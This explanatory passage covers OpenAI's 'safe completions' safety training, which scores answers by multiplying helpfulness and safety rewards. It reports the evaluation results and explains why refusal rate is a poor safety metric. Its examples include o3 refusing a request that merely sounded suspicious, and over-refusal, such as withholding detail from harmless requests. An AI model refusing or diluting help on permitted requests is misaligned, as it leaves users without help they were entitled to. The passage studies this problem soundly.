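Yuan and colleagues argue that safety training should not target the decision to refuse. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, although the information was equally dangerous either way. The model had learned from refusal training to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

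*Safe completions* reward the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness, $h$, and another scores safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or pointing to a safer option. Some invented scores for answers to a risky request show the effect:

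| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General answer with a little risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the dangerous answer would get 1.0 and the curt refusal 1.1, which is nearly the same. Multiplying the scores instead gives a seriously unsafe answer zero, however helpful it is. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that an answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a completely safe one if it is helpful enough. Safe RLHF and SafeDPO are meant to enforce a fixed safety limit, while this reward allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness near the limit.

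To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer than the other when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the prompt was harmless or openly malicious. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

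Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training has the best evidence, among the designs here, of reducing the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, because the two versions differed only in their safety training and both people and automated judges assessed them on both goals. However, OpenAI tested its own method, and the prompts aren't public.

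On malicious requests for illicit help, the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably mild, because a smaller share of its unsafe answers were seriously harmful. But adding mild failures lowers that share even if the number of serious ones stays the same. The human ratings are better evidence because they cover all the answers. Reviewers gave the worst safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion version.

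### Refusal rate after safe completions

For a model trained this way, a falling refusal rate is an even poorer indicator of safety. For example, a model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and give dangerous help on the other 10. After safe-completion training, it might refuse 55, give safe general information on 37 and give dangerous help on 8. It would be slightly safer even though its refusal rate had dropped by 35 points.

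Counting partial refusals as refusals doesn't fix this. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail may be ideal for a harmful request, but the same caution on a harmless request withholds something the user should have had. Kim and colleagues therefore count partial refusals of harmless prompts as over-refusal.

Developers who adopt safe completions therefore need to measure how often responses are unsafe and, preferably, how serious each failure is. They also need a separate helpfulness score for harmless requests.
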